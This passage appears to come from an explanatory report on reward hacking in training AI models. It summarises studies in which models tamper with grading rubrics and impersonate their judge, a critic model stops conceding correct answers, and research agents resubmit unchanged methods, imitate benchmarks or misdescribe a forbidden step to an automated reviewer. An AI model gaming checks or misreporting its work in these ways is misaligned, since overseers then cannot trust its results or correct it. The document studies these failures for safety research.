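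Reward hacking may also affect a model's behaviour beyond the task where the model learns it. In a study of production training, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) observed that reward hacking can lead to emergent misalignment, in which a model starts to misbehave in ways that nobody rewarded (cited in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*). Developers therefore need to check more than the rate of hacking on coding tasks.

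### Training models not to hack

If developers can measure a kind of hacking, they can train against it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do this for ten kinds of misbehaviour, including reward hacking. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one processor and kept refining the best ones for up to two days.

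For reward hacking, they trained a model with 2 billion parameters. The tests they could optimise included questions that reveal how an answer will be scored and a chance for the model to tamper with its own grading rubric. A separate test, which the agents never saw, used text adventures in which the choices that earn the most points are unethical. The best method improved on the untrained model there too, as it did for the other nine kinds of misbehaviour. (Anthropic's widely visible figure from this study, that automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and humans 20%, is for deception, and the human researchers had no chance to revise their ideas.)

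The number of tests mattered, as the improvement did not generalise when the agents optimised a single benchmark. This fits the theories of omitted qualities, since one benchmark leaves more ways than several would to raise the score without changing the underlying behaviour.

The fix for reward hacking also lowered the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems by 10 percentage points. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, but with only 200 to 300 questions per test, a loss had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count as clear. Scores for following instructions fell after the fixes for all ten kinds of misbehaviour, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each fall could be chance, but the probability of all ten falling by chance would be about 1 in 1,000 if the runs were independent (own calculation). They are not fully independent, because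 some share a starting model. The most likely explanation is that the agents had no reason to protect ability above the minimum, which fits Holmström and Milgrom's argument that agents neglect work they are not rewarded for.

The agents also cheated in their own research. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In two thirds of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that random variation would raise its score. In others, agents built training data that imitated the benchmarks, or misdescribed a forbidden step to the automated reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method. The 2.4% includes only cheating that a monitor detected, and the agents had not been strongly trained to evade the monitor.

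*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that, even when nobody cheats, AI-assisted safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that a model is safe. Known types of reward hacking are among the easier cases, because a benchmark can show whether a fix works. It is harder to be confident about a type of hacking that has no benchmark.

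### Adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried changing the evaluation. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with rewards from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, that judged whether the final answer was right. They knew the correct answers but used them only to track progress.

With the judge alone, reward kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. The trained model learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and did so in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all by 60%. The judge's reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Unlike in the October experiment, true performance clearly declined.

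In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, who tried to convince the judge that the solution was wrong. The solver's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the rest. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the judge alone, and held up for the rest of training. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the judge alone.

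The gain in peak accuracy is modest, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics make it look more certain than it is. The absence of a later fall matters more, because a developer who has no correct answers can't tell when to stop training. But slower learning might explain some of that stability. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so they might not have reached the point where accuracy falls.

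In one version of its instructions, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded only for defeating the solver, and by late in training it rarely conceded. It learned the same adversarial style, including quibbles about wording, whichever instructions it received, which is further evidence that trained behaviour follows the reward. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long criticism. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but also stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors in full. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads to hacking the judge by default unless there is some such restriction.

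Two simpler changes led to faster hacking: asking the judge to choose between two solutions, and making the solver write in short numbered steps. Adding a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than having no critic.

Debate is well suited to mathematics because a critic can point to a definite error. It may help less with a research summary or advice, where it is harder to tell a sound objection from a merely persuasive one.

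### What a cheating rate can say about the theorems

A model can fall short without cheating, so a low cheating rate does not refute a theorem about shortfalls. In the October experiment, Wang and colleagues searched 46,500 outputs for text addressed to the grader and found no genuine example, so a test for that kind of cheating would have given a rate of zero. Yet training on the proxy missed about a third of the available improvement. Training had favoured formatting, length and confident detail, which do not look like violations in any single answer.

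The theory also does not predict a particular cheating rate. Proposition 1 gives only the direction in which effort moves. Even an exact value of λ would not give the rate, because the rate also depends on how often tasks offer a loophole. If a developer closed every loophole in a set of coding tests, the measured rate would drop to zero without any change in the model.

Wang and Huang's model also doesn't cover editing an impossible test in order to pass it, because every quality in the model has some true value and this behaviour has none.

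When developers train a model against a known form of hacking, the absence of that form becomes one of the qualities they measure, so according to the theory the form should become rarer. Testing for the same form again can't show whether the model now neglects something else. To find out, the developers would need to measure qualities that played no part in training, both before and after it, as Chen and colleagues did with mathematics and instruction-following.

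The comparison between proxy-trained and gold-trained models comes closer to measuring a shortfall. If there had been no shortfall, the theorem would still be valid, but at least one of its premises would have been false for that system. Such comparisons need a trusted measure of quality, and a developer who has one that is practical to use would normally train on it.
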